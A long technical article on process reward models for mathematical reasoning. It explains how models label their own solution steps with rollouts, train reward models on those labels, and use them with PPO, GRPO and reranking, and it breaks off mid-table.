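# Language models that label their own reasoning steps, train a reward model on the labels and are optimised and reranked by it

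## What the loop is and what it takes from outside

Large language models solve mathematics problems by writing out lines of working that lead to an answer. In one family of training methods, the model also grades individual lines of its own solutions, and its developers use the grades to train a second model, called a reward model, which outputs only a score. They then train the first model to score well, and when it answers a problem, they use the reward model to choose among several of its attempts. The improved model can then grade its own work to begin another round.

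*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a closed loop in which data about steps is used to train a reward model, which is then used to produce better data. This suggests that a model could keep improving without human help. Whether it can depends on where the gains stop, and on how much of each gain comes from the model's own judgement rather than from things people supplied, such as a list of correct answers.

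### One word problem through four stages

GSM8K is a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each takes two to eight steps to solve. In one problem, paraphrased here, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the task is to find how many each person gets. The answer is 6.

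The language model that writes the solutions, and that the whole procedure is meant to improve, is the *policy*. Suppose it writes three solutions:

- Solution A: "4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies. 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. 96 ÷ 16 = 6."
- Solution B: "4 + 2 = 6 dozen cookies. 6 × 12 = 72 cookies. 72 ÷ 16 = 4.5."
- Solution C: "4 × 24 = 96 dozen cookies. 96 ÷ 16 = 6."

Each sentence here is a *step*. (The solutions, and the counts and scores that follow, are invented for illustration.)

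The model first gives each step a *step label*, a rating of how good the step is. It can read the step and judge it, or it can continue from the step to a final answer several times. These continuations are called *rollouts*. If six of eight rollouts from A's first step reach the correct answer, 6, and none of the eight from B's first step do, A's step gets a good label and B's gets a bad one. Using rollouts requires an *answer key*, the known correct final answers to the training problems. Rollouts can also give a false step a good label. In solution C, "96 dozen" is false, but a rollout from there can easily divide 96 by 16 and reach the right answer.

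With enough labelled steps, developers can train the reward model, which is usually also a language model. It reads the problem and the solution so far and returns a number, say between 0 and 1. A *process reward model* gives a number for every step, so it might score B's opening line at 0.1. An *outcome reward model* gives one number for the whole solution, and its training data usually record only whether the final answer matched the key. In those data, A and C would count as equally good. Once trained, either kind can score solutions to new problems without a key.

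In the third stage, the policy writes new solutions to the cookie problem and thousands of others, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then uses the scores to adjust the policy, to make steps like "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" more probable and steps like "4 + 2 = 6 dozen" less probable. If the reward model gives high scores to mistaken steps, the policy learns those too.

The last stage is *reranking*, which does not change the policy. Suppose the trained policy attempts the problem five times, getting 6 twice and 4.5 three times. The reward model scores the two solutions that reach 6 at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other three at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. *Best-of-N* sampling keeps the solution with the top score, so it returns 6. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and also returns 6, which totals 1.7 against 0.4 for 4.5. A *round* is one full pass through labelling, reward-model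 training and policy training.

### Why anyone wanted scores for steps

Outcome reward models came earlier and needed less labelling. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a "verifier" on the marks. Using it to pick among 100 new solutions helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. They already knew that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning and are still marked right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct total for two days, 12.

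Wrong answers raise a different issue. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) argues that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one failed adds little information. The reward model has to work out where the solution went wrong, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. In solution B, the second and third lines do correct arithmetic on a wrong number from the first. A step label marks the first line as the error, so the reward model doesn't have to infer it.

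The first step labels for this purpose came from people. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. They trained a process reward model on these labels. At each point in a solution, they sampled 96 candidate next steps from the policy and used the reward model to select one, then trained the policy on the resulting solutions. They also used the same reward model to rerank the final answers.

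A policy trained only to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3 percent of the GSM8K test problems wrong when a simple vote among its answers decided the result. Reranking with the process reward model cut the error rate to 14.1 percent, and also training the policy against that model cut it to 12.9 percent. Reranking therefore accounted for 8.2 of the 9.4 percentage points of improvement. Among problems with a correct final answer, the share with a faulty step fell from 11.4 to 3.8 percent, though these estimates rest on 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed.

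The same procedure with an outcome reward model, which never saw a human step label, reached 12.7 and 3.4 percent, so the expensive labels brought no measurable gain on grade-school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the outcome model had learned to check steps anyway, because recognising a sound step is easier than computing the answer. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the kind of labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. They warned that this might not hold in other fields, because bad steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics but may do so more often elsewhere.

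Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, got a different result on MATH, a much harder set of problems. They collected 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and the process reward model clearly outperformed the outcome reward model. On recent school and competition exams, choosing among 100 solutions per question, it found the right answer 72.9 percent of the time, against 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model. Because the two had trained on different data, the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, and the process reward model won again. Although the paper is best known for its human labels, they would have been too expensive for this comparison, so the large process reward model labelled the steps used to train the small ones. The paper used its reward models only for reranking and left training the policy for later.

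Finding people who can do this marking is slow. Of 91 candidates for the DeepMind study, 21 passed a qualifying test, and the team later discarded the work of four of them, leaving 9,856 labels. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) still calls step labels the gold standard, but expensive, because an expert or a formal proof checker has to go through every step. *ScalePRM* (2025) notes that even the OpenAI collection covers only 12,000 problems, and that the automatic substitutes in use require correct answers instead. In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts and an answer key, and the policy still improved.

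Other developers dropped the step scores and trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 on automatic checks of the final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach with substantial progress in mathematics and code. A loop built on step scores therefore has a strong and simpler competitor wherever an answer key exists.

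### The baseline that needs no reward model

An even simpler way to choose among several answers is *majority voting*, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect solutions tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, without extra training or labels.

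The gain depends on what the model can already do. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, only improved from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. Voting also fails when too many attempts make the same mistake. In the cookie example, three of the five attempts did so, and the vote returns the wrong answer, 4.5. The method also needs answers that can be matched against each other, which rules out proofs and essays.

Wang and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its own solutions did not improve the vote, at least when measured by the probability it had assigned to each solution, adjusted for length. Weighting the solutions by this probability gave 74.1 percent accuracy, no better than counting them equally. The model had assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

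To show that a learned reward model adds anything beyond counting answers, reranking with it has to beat a vote over the same samples, not just a single answer. In the OpenAI exam test, voting scored 61.3 percent. The outcome reward model beat that narrowly, with 63.8 percent, and the process reward model beat it by a wide margin, with 72.9 percent.

### What comes from outside

AlphaZero is a famous example of a system that succeeded by training on its own output and its own evaluations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It used one neural network with two outputs, a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimated how the game would end. It started from random play. A search guided by the network chose moves for both sides, and after each game training pulled the move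 probabilities towards the search's choices and the value towards the actual result. Within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. The two outputs resemble a policy and a process reward model, but the rules of the game scored every final position as a loss, a draw or a win, so each game's result could correct wrong value estimates. The rules can also score any new game the system plays, whereas an answer key covers only the problems on it. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to apply AlphaZero's approach to language in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, and named imperfect feedback as one of the main obstacles.

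To see how closed a given loop is, one can ask who supplied four things.

The easiest outside input to overlook is the set of problems, which somebody chose for their useful difficulty and definite answers. The answer key matters more. If labels come from comparing rollouts with a key, the labels' correctness judgements come from the key and the model supplies only the attempts. The starting model and its fine-tuning data can include a good deal of outside help that is easy to miss, since worked solutions from people or another model may already contain the skill that the loop seems to produce. A separate model that writes the rollouts is also an outside input.

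The last thing the loop takes from outside is the final test, which should have played no part in training. Uesato and colleagues chose the best of five training passes by its error on the test set, which makes their result look slightly better than it should. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 MATH test problems into their training data and tested on the remaining 500. This is sound, but anyone who trains a model on their labels and then tests it on the full MATH test set is testing it partly on problems it saw in training.

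| Outside input | Uesato and colleagues | *MATH-SHEPHERD* | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K | GSM8K and MATH | GSM8K and MATH, plus synthetic variants |
| Answer key | Yes; annotators also saw reference solutions | Yes, for every step label | 7,500 final answers for each data set |
| Starting model and fine-tuning data | 70B model, human-written solutions | Mistral-7B, MetaMATH solutions; a separate LLemma-7B for rollouts | Llama-2-70b or WizardMath-70B; a separate Abel-7B for rollouts |
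| Final test | GSM8K test set, also used to pick the best pass | GSM8K and MATH test sets | GSM8K test set and part of MATH's |

The right-hand column shows why these questions matter. Tian and colleagues say their system, AlphaLLM, improves a model "without additional annotations". That is true of step labels, but WizardMath had already learned from 96,000 annotated examples, and on MATH the outcome reward model could use sympy, a program for exact algebra. Accuracy was 38.8 percent without sympy, and 44.1 and 45.4 percent for the two versions that had it. On GSM8K, the headline gain was from 57.8 to 92.0 percent, but the trained policy reached only 73.7 percent by itself. The rest of the gain came from a search at answering time, guided by scoring models that had learned from the answer key.

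Most published loops are only partly closed. Yang and colleagues rank methods from L0, where people provide an answer or a judgement for each training problem, to L4, an idealised state in which the policy, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. They keep a method at L0 if every new problem still needs a new reference answer, even when a machine marks the answers. They place models that train their own evaluators higher, in a border zone, and find that many of these still start from supervised training or rely on prompts and judging formats that people wrote.

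## How a model labels its own steps and trains a reward model on them

*MATH-SHEPHERD* replaces human annotators with rollouts and defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The idea comes from game-playing programs, which can estimate how good a position is by playing on from it many times.

### From rollouts to labels

For one problem with a known answer, the procedure is:

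1. Sample a solution from the policy and cut it into steps, for instance at line breaks.
2. Give the problem and the first *i* steps to a language model, the *completer*, and sample N separate rollouts from there to a final answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key and count the matches.
4. Turn the count into a label for step *i*, then move on to the next step.

The completer can be the policy itself or a separate model. *MATH-SHEPHERD* sampled 15 solutions to each training problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and labelled each step using N = 8 completions. This gave about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

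There are two common ways to turn the count into a label. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, and 0 if none does. The *soft label* is the fraction of rollouts that reach it. Suppose the policy makes an arithmetic slip in the cookie problem, where the correct answer is 6 (the counts are again invented):

| Step | Correct rollouts out of 8 | Hard label | Soft label |
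|---|---|---|---|
| "Two dozen is 24 cookies." | 5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| "4 × 24 = 86 cookies." | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| "86 ÷ 16 is about 5." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is false, since 4 × 24 is 96, but one rollout redid the multiplication and still reached the correct answer, 6. The step therefore gets the same hard label as the true step before it, and the first error appears one line too late. The soft labels for the two steps differ.

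Let *rᵢ* be the reward model's score for step *i*, between 0 and 1, and *yᵢ* the label. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps:

loss = −Σ [ *yᵢ* log *rᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *rᵢ*) ]

Each term is smallest when the score equals the label. Training therefore moves the score of "4 × 24 = 86" towards 1 with the hard label and towards 0.125 with the soft label. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.6 for that step gives a loss of 0.51 under the hard label and 0.87 under the soft one. A score of 0.125 gives a loss of 2.08 under the hard label and 0.38 under the soft one.

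The *MATH-SHEPHERD* team chose hard labels for convenience. Their reward model is a language model that predicts one of two special markers after each step, meaning "has potential" or "no potential", so ordinary language-model training works unchanged. They found that soft labels made no substantial difference to reranking. But in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that soft labels made their reward model better at classifying steps. On a small test set built from MATH problems, it classified 70.1 percent of steps correctly after training on soft labels and 63.3 percent after training on hard ones.

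### How extra rollouts can make a label worse

The reasoning behind the hard rule is that if some continuation reaches the right answer, the steps so far should be sound, because a valid argument shouldn't get from a false line to the truth. Luo and colleagues reason this way, setting false positives aside. But rollouts aren't always valid arguments, since they can silently drop a false line or go back and correct it.

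If a rollout from a flawed step has probability *p* of still reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of N rollouts does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. When *p* is 5 percent, the hard rule labels the step good 18.5 percent of the time at N = 4, 34 percent at N = 8, 56 percent at N = 16 and 96 percent at N = 64. More rollouts therefore make the hard label for this step less accurate, while the soft label settles near 0.05.

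More rollouts can also help, though. A correct step early in a very hard problem may lead to the right answer only 5 percent of the time, because the completer usually goes wrong later. The hard rule wrongly labels this step bad 66 percent of the time at N = 8, but only 4 percent of the time at N = 64. However, this step produces the same counts as the flawed one, so no value of N or cut-off on the count can distinguish the two.

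*MATH-SHEPHERD* checked some labels by hand and found that hard labels became less accurate as N rose above 4, which it attributed to false positives. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in a data set of 565,000 solutions to problems with images. The data set uses hard labels with N = 16, and only 3.57 percent of its 3.17 million steps are labelled bad. In the quarter of solutions with the lowest average success rates, many steps were labelled good only because a few rollouts succeeded by luck.

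Li and colleagues trained one reward model on that quarter of the data and another on an equally large selection that favoured solutions containing both good and bad steps. The two selections had similar shares of bad labels, but the second had higher success rates and produced the better reward model.

Their explanation treats the reward model as a logistic regression. Let *q* be the probability that a step with given features is correct. With clean labels, the average squared size of the training update from that step is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), so the most informative steps are those with *q* closest to 0.5. If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, the expression becomes (1 − 4η)*q*(1 − *q*) + η. At η = 0.1, the informative term shrinks by 40 percent and noise adds a constant 0.1, and by η = 0.25 the informative term has fallen to zero.

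Li and colleagues acknowledge that real label errors aren't random in this way, but they used the model of random errors to choose which data to keep. They ranked solutions by how well each mixed good and bad steps and how reliable its good labels were. A reward model trained on the top 10 percent was as accurate, measured against human step labels, as one trained on all the data. Many of the extra rollout labels had therefore taken compute to produce without improving accuracy.

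### What the label measures

A reward model trained on rollout labels estimates the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a given point. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, stress that this is different from whether the step is correct. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, make the same point by comparing completers. A step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it, but its rollout label does. A strong completer can recover from the wrong step "4 × 24 = 86" often enough to give it a high soft label, while a weak completer may fail so often that a good opening line gets a low label.

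Soft labels don't solve this. Nearly every rollout from the false "96 dozen" in solution C could reach 6, which would put the step's soft label close to 1.

Ding and colleagues compared where rollouts and people located the first error in a solution. Rollouts placed it too early mostly on problems that the completer seldom solved, where they failed even from correct opening steps. With a strong completer, they placed it too late mostly on problems that it usually solved, because it could recover from early mistakes. A better completer can therefore label fewer correct steps as wrong but more wrong steps as correct. When the policy is its own completer, the same step can also get a different label in the next round.

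How much this matters depends on what the reward model is used for. The chance of success from the current step is useful for choosing which of several half-finished solutions to continue, but it is the wrong quantity for checking whether the working is sound. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) points out that researchers use the name "process reward model" for models that score either the chance of success or the soundness of the working.

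Several groups have tried to make the label better reflect whether the step is correct. Xie and colleagues had another language model check whether each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step, and counted those that did as failures for that step. In the cookie example, the one success from "4 × 24 = 86" would no longer count, and both labels would drop to 0. This helps with false positives, but a good step is still mislabelled if the completer fails to build on it.

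Without using a second model, Ding and colleagues divided each step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. A step with a 25 percent success rate gets 0.5 if the completer normally succeeds in half its attempts at the problem, and 1 if it normally succeeds in a quarter. This makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable.

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the reward model instead. For each step, their model estimates a probability *a* that the step breaks sound reasoning and a probability *b* that it repairs an earlier error. If *g* is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is *g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)*b*. A mistake can therefore lower the score for a few steps without keeping it low for the rest of the solution.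 However, the system learns partly from human step labels.

### Finding the first error by halving

Luo and colleagues at Google developed OmegaPRM, a faster way to find the first error in a solution than checking every step. It starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and samples rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as sound and checks the middle of the second half; otherwise, it checks the middle of the first half. It keeps halving until the remaining piece is short enough to count as a single step. With eight rollouts per check, a 16-step solution needs four checks and 32 rollouts, compared with 128 rollouts for checking every step.

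The halving search uses the hard rule at every check, so one lucky rollout can make it search the wrong half. If 5 percent of rollouts from a check on or after a flawed step still reach the right answer, the search has a 34 percent chance of moving past the real error and never returning to it. To reduce such mistakes, Luo and colleagues first ran 32 rollouts on each training question and discarded questions that the model always or never solved. The rule tends to label flawed steps good on easy questions and sound steps bad on very hard ones.

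OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts. Each rollout with a wrong answer becomes another solution to search. It shares its opening steps with the solution it came from, so the solutions to one problem form a branching tree. The search gives priority to wrong rollouts that are short and that started from a point with a high success rate *s*, since a high success rate means the policy usually avoids the mistakes they contain. The priority is 0.5^(1 − *s*) × 0.9^(length/500), with length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), plus a bonus for starting points that the search has rarely visited. Without the bonus, a 500-token wrong rollout scores 0.84 if it started from a point with a 90 percent success rate and 0.48 if the success rate was 10 percent.

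For the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled examples, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from the step-by-step method. The effect on answers was much smaller. Plain majority voting over 64 samples raised the score of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems from 51 to 67.2 percent, and weighting the votes by the reward model's scores added only 2.2 points, to reach the headline figure of 69.4 percent. A reward model trained on Luo and colleagues' own step-by-step rollout labels gave no improvement over majority voting. Luo and colleagues describe the process as free of human supervision, but acknowledge that it needs questions with known answers.

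### Values from tree search, and learning only their order

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, get their labels from a search that builds solutions one step at a time. For each step, the policy generates candidates, normally eight, each with matching Python code. The search drops any candidate whose code fails to run. It then favours candidates that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and continues until it reaches a final answer.

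A correct answer adds 1 to the total of every step on the path, and a wrong answer subtracts 1. A step's value is its total divided by the number of visits. If four paths go through a step and three end correctly, its value is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Each path contributes to the value of every step on it, whereas a rollout in the *MATH-SHEPHERD* method labels only the step it started from. But with the default of 16 search rollouts per problem, steps on rarely visited branches get values based on very few results.

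Guan and colleagues argue that these values can separate good steps from bad ones but are too imprecise to say how good a step is. They therefore train their reward model, the *process preference model*, only on which step is better. For each step position they take the two candidates with the highest values, from paths that end correctly, and the two with the lowest values, from paths that end wrongly. All four follow the same earlier steps. This makes four pairs of a good and a bad step, and the loss for each pair is:

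loss = −log σ(*r*_good − *r*_bad), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Training averages this loss over the pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two steps score equally, 0.31 when the good step scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when the bad step scores 1 higher. The search values are used only to pick the pairs, so once a pair is chosen, the loss is the same whether the good step's value was 0.9 or 0.5. Identical working rarely leads to different answers, so at the final step the method compares complete solutions.

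With the same policy, the preference model reached 89.4 percent on MATH, compared with 88.2 percent for a reward model trained to predict the values. On OlympiadBench, a harder set, the scores were 65.3 and 62.9 percent. Luo and colleagues got the opposite result. Their reward model classified 64.2 percent of steps correctly with their own version of pairwise training and 70.1 percent with soft labels.

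The two tests measure different things, which may explain the conflict. To classify steps as correct or incorrect, a reward model needs a cut-off, and a loss based only on differences between scores doesn't set one. Luo and colleagues also kept pairs in which both steps had some successful rollouts. If the two steps had success rates *p* and *q*, the target probability of preferring the first was ½(1 + *p* − *q*), or 0.75 for rates of 5/8 and 1/8. Errors in the rates therefore carried over into training. Guan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using only the highest and lowest values.

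### Step scores from final answers alone

The easiest way to label steps is to give them all the same label as the final answer. *FreePRM* (2025) treats every step as correct if the answer is right and every step as incorrect if the answer is wrong. In the table above, it would label "Two dozen is 24 cookies" incorrect because of a later mistake, even though the step is true. The method lets the reward model put some probability on a third, uncertain category, so that it doesn't have to fit every wrong label.

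Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid step labels altogether. They start with two copies of a language model and train only one of them. The other, the reference model, stays fixed. If π(*y*) is the probability that the trained copy gives to a complete solution *y*, and π_ref(*y*) is the probability under the reference model, the reward for the solution is:

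*r*(*y*) = β log [ π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ]

Here β is a constant, set to 0.05 in their experiments. One version of the training uses the earlier cross-entropy loss, with σ(*r*(*y*)) as the score and one label per solution, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Relative to the reference model, training therefore raises the probability of solutions with right answers and lowers the probability of those with wrong answers.

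The step scores then come from a basic property of language models. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its successive steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. The term for step *t* is its reward:

*r_t* = β log [ π(*y_t* | earlier steps) / π_ref(*y_t* | earlier steps) ]

If the trained copy gives a step twice the probability the reference model does, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035, and if it gives half, the reward is about −0.035.

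It isn't obvious that these terms should reflect a step's prospects. Yuan and colleagues prove that they do, in a particular sense. Let *q_t* be the sum of the rewards up to step *t*. Then:

*q_t* = β log E[ e^(*r*(*y*)/β) ]

E averages over every way the reference model might finish the solution. The proof starts from the definition of *r*, which makes e^(*r*(*y*)/β) equal to the ratio π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*). Weighting each ending by its probability under the reference model cancels that ending's part of the denominator. The trained copy's probabilities for all possible endings add up to 1, which leaves only the ratio for the steps already written.

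So *q_t* takes account of the possible endings, as rollouts do, but without sampling any. It lies between the average reward of those endings (the soft label) and the highest reward among them (the hard label). A large β brings it closer to the average and a small β closer to the maximum. But the formula holds even for a badly trained copy. It describes the reward the model has learned, not the real chance of a correct answer, so the accuracy of the scores depends on how well the model was trained on outcomes.

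The scores compared well with rollout labels. Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, then had them choose among three other models' solutions to MATH problems. Their best version, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, averaged 50.4 percent. The cross-entropy version averaged 48.4 percent, and their own implementation of *MATH-SHEPHERD*, trained on the same data, averaged 47.8 percent. Further training on rollout labels didn't improve the best version, although they caution that the labels were noisy and a better algorithm might have made use of them. Learning to score also made the model worse at solving problems. The original model got 45.2 percent on MATH, and the cross-entropy version got only 28.6 percent.

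A later system, PRIME, uses these implicit rewards while training a policy. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps updating the reward model based on whether the policy's latest answers are right or wrong.

### The cost in rollouts

The table compares the rollouts needed to score one ten-step solution, with eight rollouts per check for methods that use checks. It doesn't count sampling the solution itself. The last row is a method that Gadetsky and colleagues developed. A language model reads the solution, and the probabilities it assigns to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step indicate where the first error is.

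| Method | Extra rollouts | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from every step (*MATH-SHEPHERD*) | 80 | Yes |
| Halving (Luo and colleagues) | Up to 32 | Yes |
| Tree search (Guan and colleagues) | 16 per problem, shared by every solution in the tree | Yes |
| Copying the final verdict (*FreePRM*) | None | Yes |
| Ratio of two models (Yuan and colleagues) | None | Yes |
| Probabilities of correctness marks (Gadetsky and colleagues) | None | No |

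Yuan and colleagues found that the *MATH-SHEPHERD* method took 38.8 times as much computation as their cross-entropy version, counting both data collection and training. Their method moves some of the computation to the scoring stage, because scoring a solution normally means running two models, one of them a reference model. They could leave out the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy when the starting model had already been trained on preferences.

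Guan and colleagues applied the tree search to 747,000 problems, so a standard round took about 12 million search rollouts, even though searching a single problem seems to take little compute. Each search rollout also takes more compute than an ordinary one, since the policy has to write several candidates at each new point in the tree.

Ding and colleagues ran ordinary rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers, and only for problems that the completer could usually solve. For those problems, they labelled every step correct in any solution with a right answer. With a small completer of 1.5 billion parameters, this used 6 percent of the compute that the standard method needed. The saving depends on trusting the final answer, so a solution like C, with its "96 dozen cookies", would go into the training data with every step labelled correct.

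## How the reward model trains the policy and then picks its answers

Once the reward model is trained, its scores guide the training of the policy and are later used to select which of the trained policy's answers to keep.

### What the training aims for

Training pushes the policy towards solutions with high scores, but holds it near the model it started from. For one problem, let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy writes solution *y*, π_ref(*y*) the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and *r*(*y*) the reward. The aim is to maximise:

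*J*(π) = E[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E averages over the solutions the policy generates. The *KL divergence* is the average of log[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] over the same solutions. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy gives more probability to solutions that the starting model rarely generates. The constant β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the starting model.

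*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the KL penalty, the best policy writes the single highest-scoring solution every time, even if the reward is perfect. Voting and reranking would then have no effect, because every sampled solution would be the same.

With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

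*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, takes a few lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log[π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] + β log *Z*. (Apart from the constant, this is the implicit reward that Yuan and colleagues split into step scores.) Putting it into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves:

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

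The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

Suppose the starting model solves the cookie problem 40 percent of the time, and the reward model gives every right solution 0.9 and every wrong one 0.1. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a right solution by e^(0.8/β). That factor is about 5 at β = 0.5, which raises accuracy to 77 percent, and about 55 at β = 0.2, which raises it to 97 percent.

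The formula multiplies the probability of a false solution that scores 0.9 by the same factor as that of a true solution with the same score, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model. A solution that the starting model would never write still has zero probability. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the optimum has this form whether the reward reflects human preferences or a check against known answers.

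### How PPO and GRPO approach the optimum

Nobody can compute *Z* in practice, because it is a sum over every possible solution. Developers instead let the policy write some solutions, score them, and adjust the policy a little at a time. For each token, the training algorithm calculates an *advantage*, which is how much better the result was than expected. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

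*PPO*, short for proximal policy optimisation, gets its expectations from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward still to come. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and *A* its advantage. PPO maximises the average of:

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* )

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20 percent brings no further gain, so one batch of solutions can't move the policy far. The KL penalty grows with the policy's total distance from the starting model. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token.

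The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. It is also hard to train when only the last token receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore introduced *GRPO*, group relative policy optimisation, which drops the value model and compares solutions to the same problem with each other:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The five cookie solutions scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting the mean of 0.42 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.35 gives advantages of about 1.35, 1.07, −0.62, −0.90 and −0.90. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 solutions. It kept PPO's clipping and subtracted the KL penalty directly from the objective.

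When the reward comes from a learned model, grading on a curve like this can reinforce wrong solutions. With an answer key, a group in which every solution is wrong has identical rewards and gives the policy nothing to learn from, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out. A reward model rarely gives five identical scores, so five wrong solutions still produce an update towards whichever one scores highest. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that update about as large when the scores differ by hundredths as when they differ by half a point.

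*Reasoning Curriculum* also leaves out the KL penalty, to encourage exploration, and so does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Both check answers by rule. A learned reward gives more reason to keep the penalty, which *DeepSeekMath* describes as the standard defence against over-optimisation, where scores keep rising while true quality falls. But the penalty only limits drift from its reference model. In *DeepSeekMath*'s multi-round version of GRPO, each round starts by making the current policy the new reference, so the objective doesn't limit the policy's total drift across rounds.

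### One score at the end, or one for every step

With one score per solution, GRPO gives every token in that solution the same advantage. The failed attempt from the last section was "Two dozen is 24 cookies. 4 × 24 = 86 cookies. 86 ÷ 16 is about 5." Training penalises all three lines equally, including the first, which is correct.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried giving a reward at the end of each step. It standardised these rewards across the whole group, then set each token's advantage to the sum of the standardised rewards for its own step and all later ones. *MATH-SHEPHERD* also gave rewards at the end of each step, using PPO.

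Other recipes mix the two kinds of signal. One version tested in *ScalePRM* gives the whole-solution advantage a weight of 0.8 and the step advantage a weight of 0.2. Another makes no update for a step marked correct in a failed solution or incorrect in a successful one.

When rewards add up across the steps of a solution, the policy learns to maximise their total. The reward for each step determines whether a high total still indicates a correct answer.

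### Paying for progress leaves the goal unchanged

Suppose each step earns the change it makes in the estimated chance of success. Let *V*₀ be that chance before the first step and *V_t* the chance after step *t*. After the last step *T*, the answer key settles the matter, so *V_T* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Step *t* earns *V_t* − *V_(t−1)*, and the total is:

(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + … + (*V_T* − *V_(T−1)*) = *V_T* − *V*₀

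Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last values remain. *V*₀ is the same for every solution to a given problem, so the policy with the highest expected total is also the one that most often gets the right answer.

Here is the failed cookie attempt, using the soft labels from before and assuming that the policy solves the problem half the time:

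| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Reward | Reward from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
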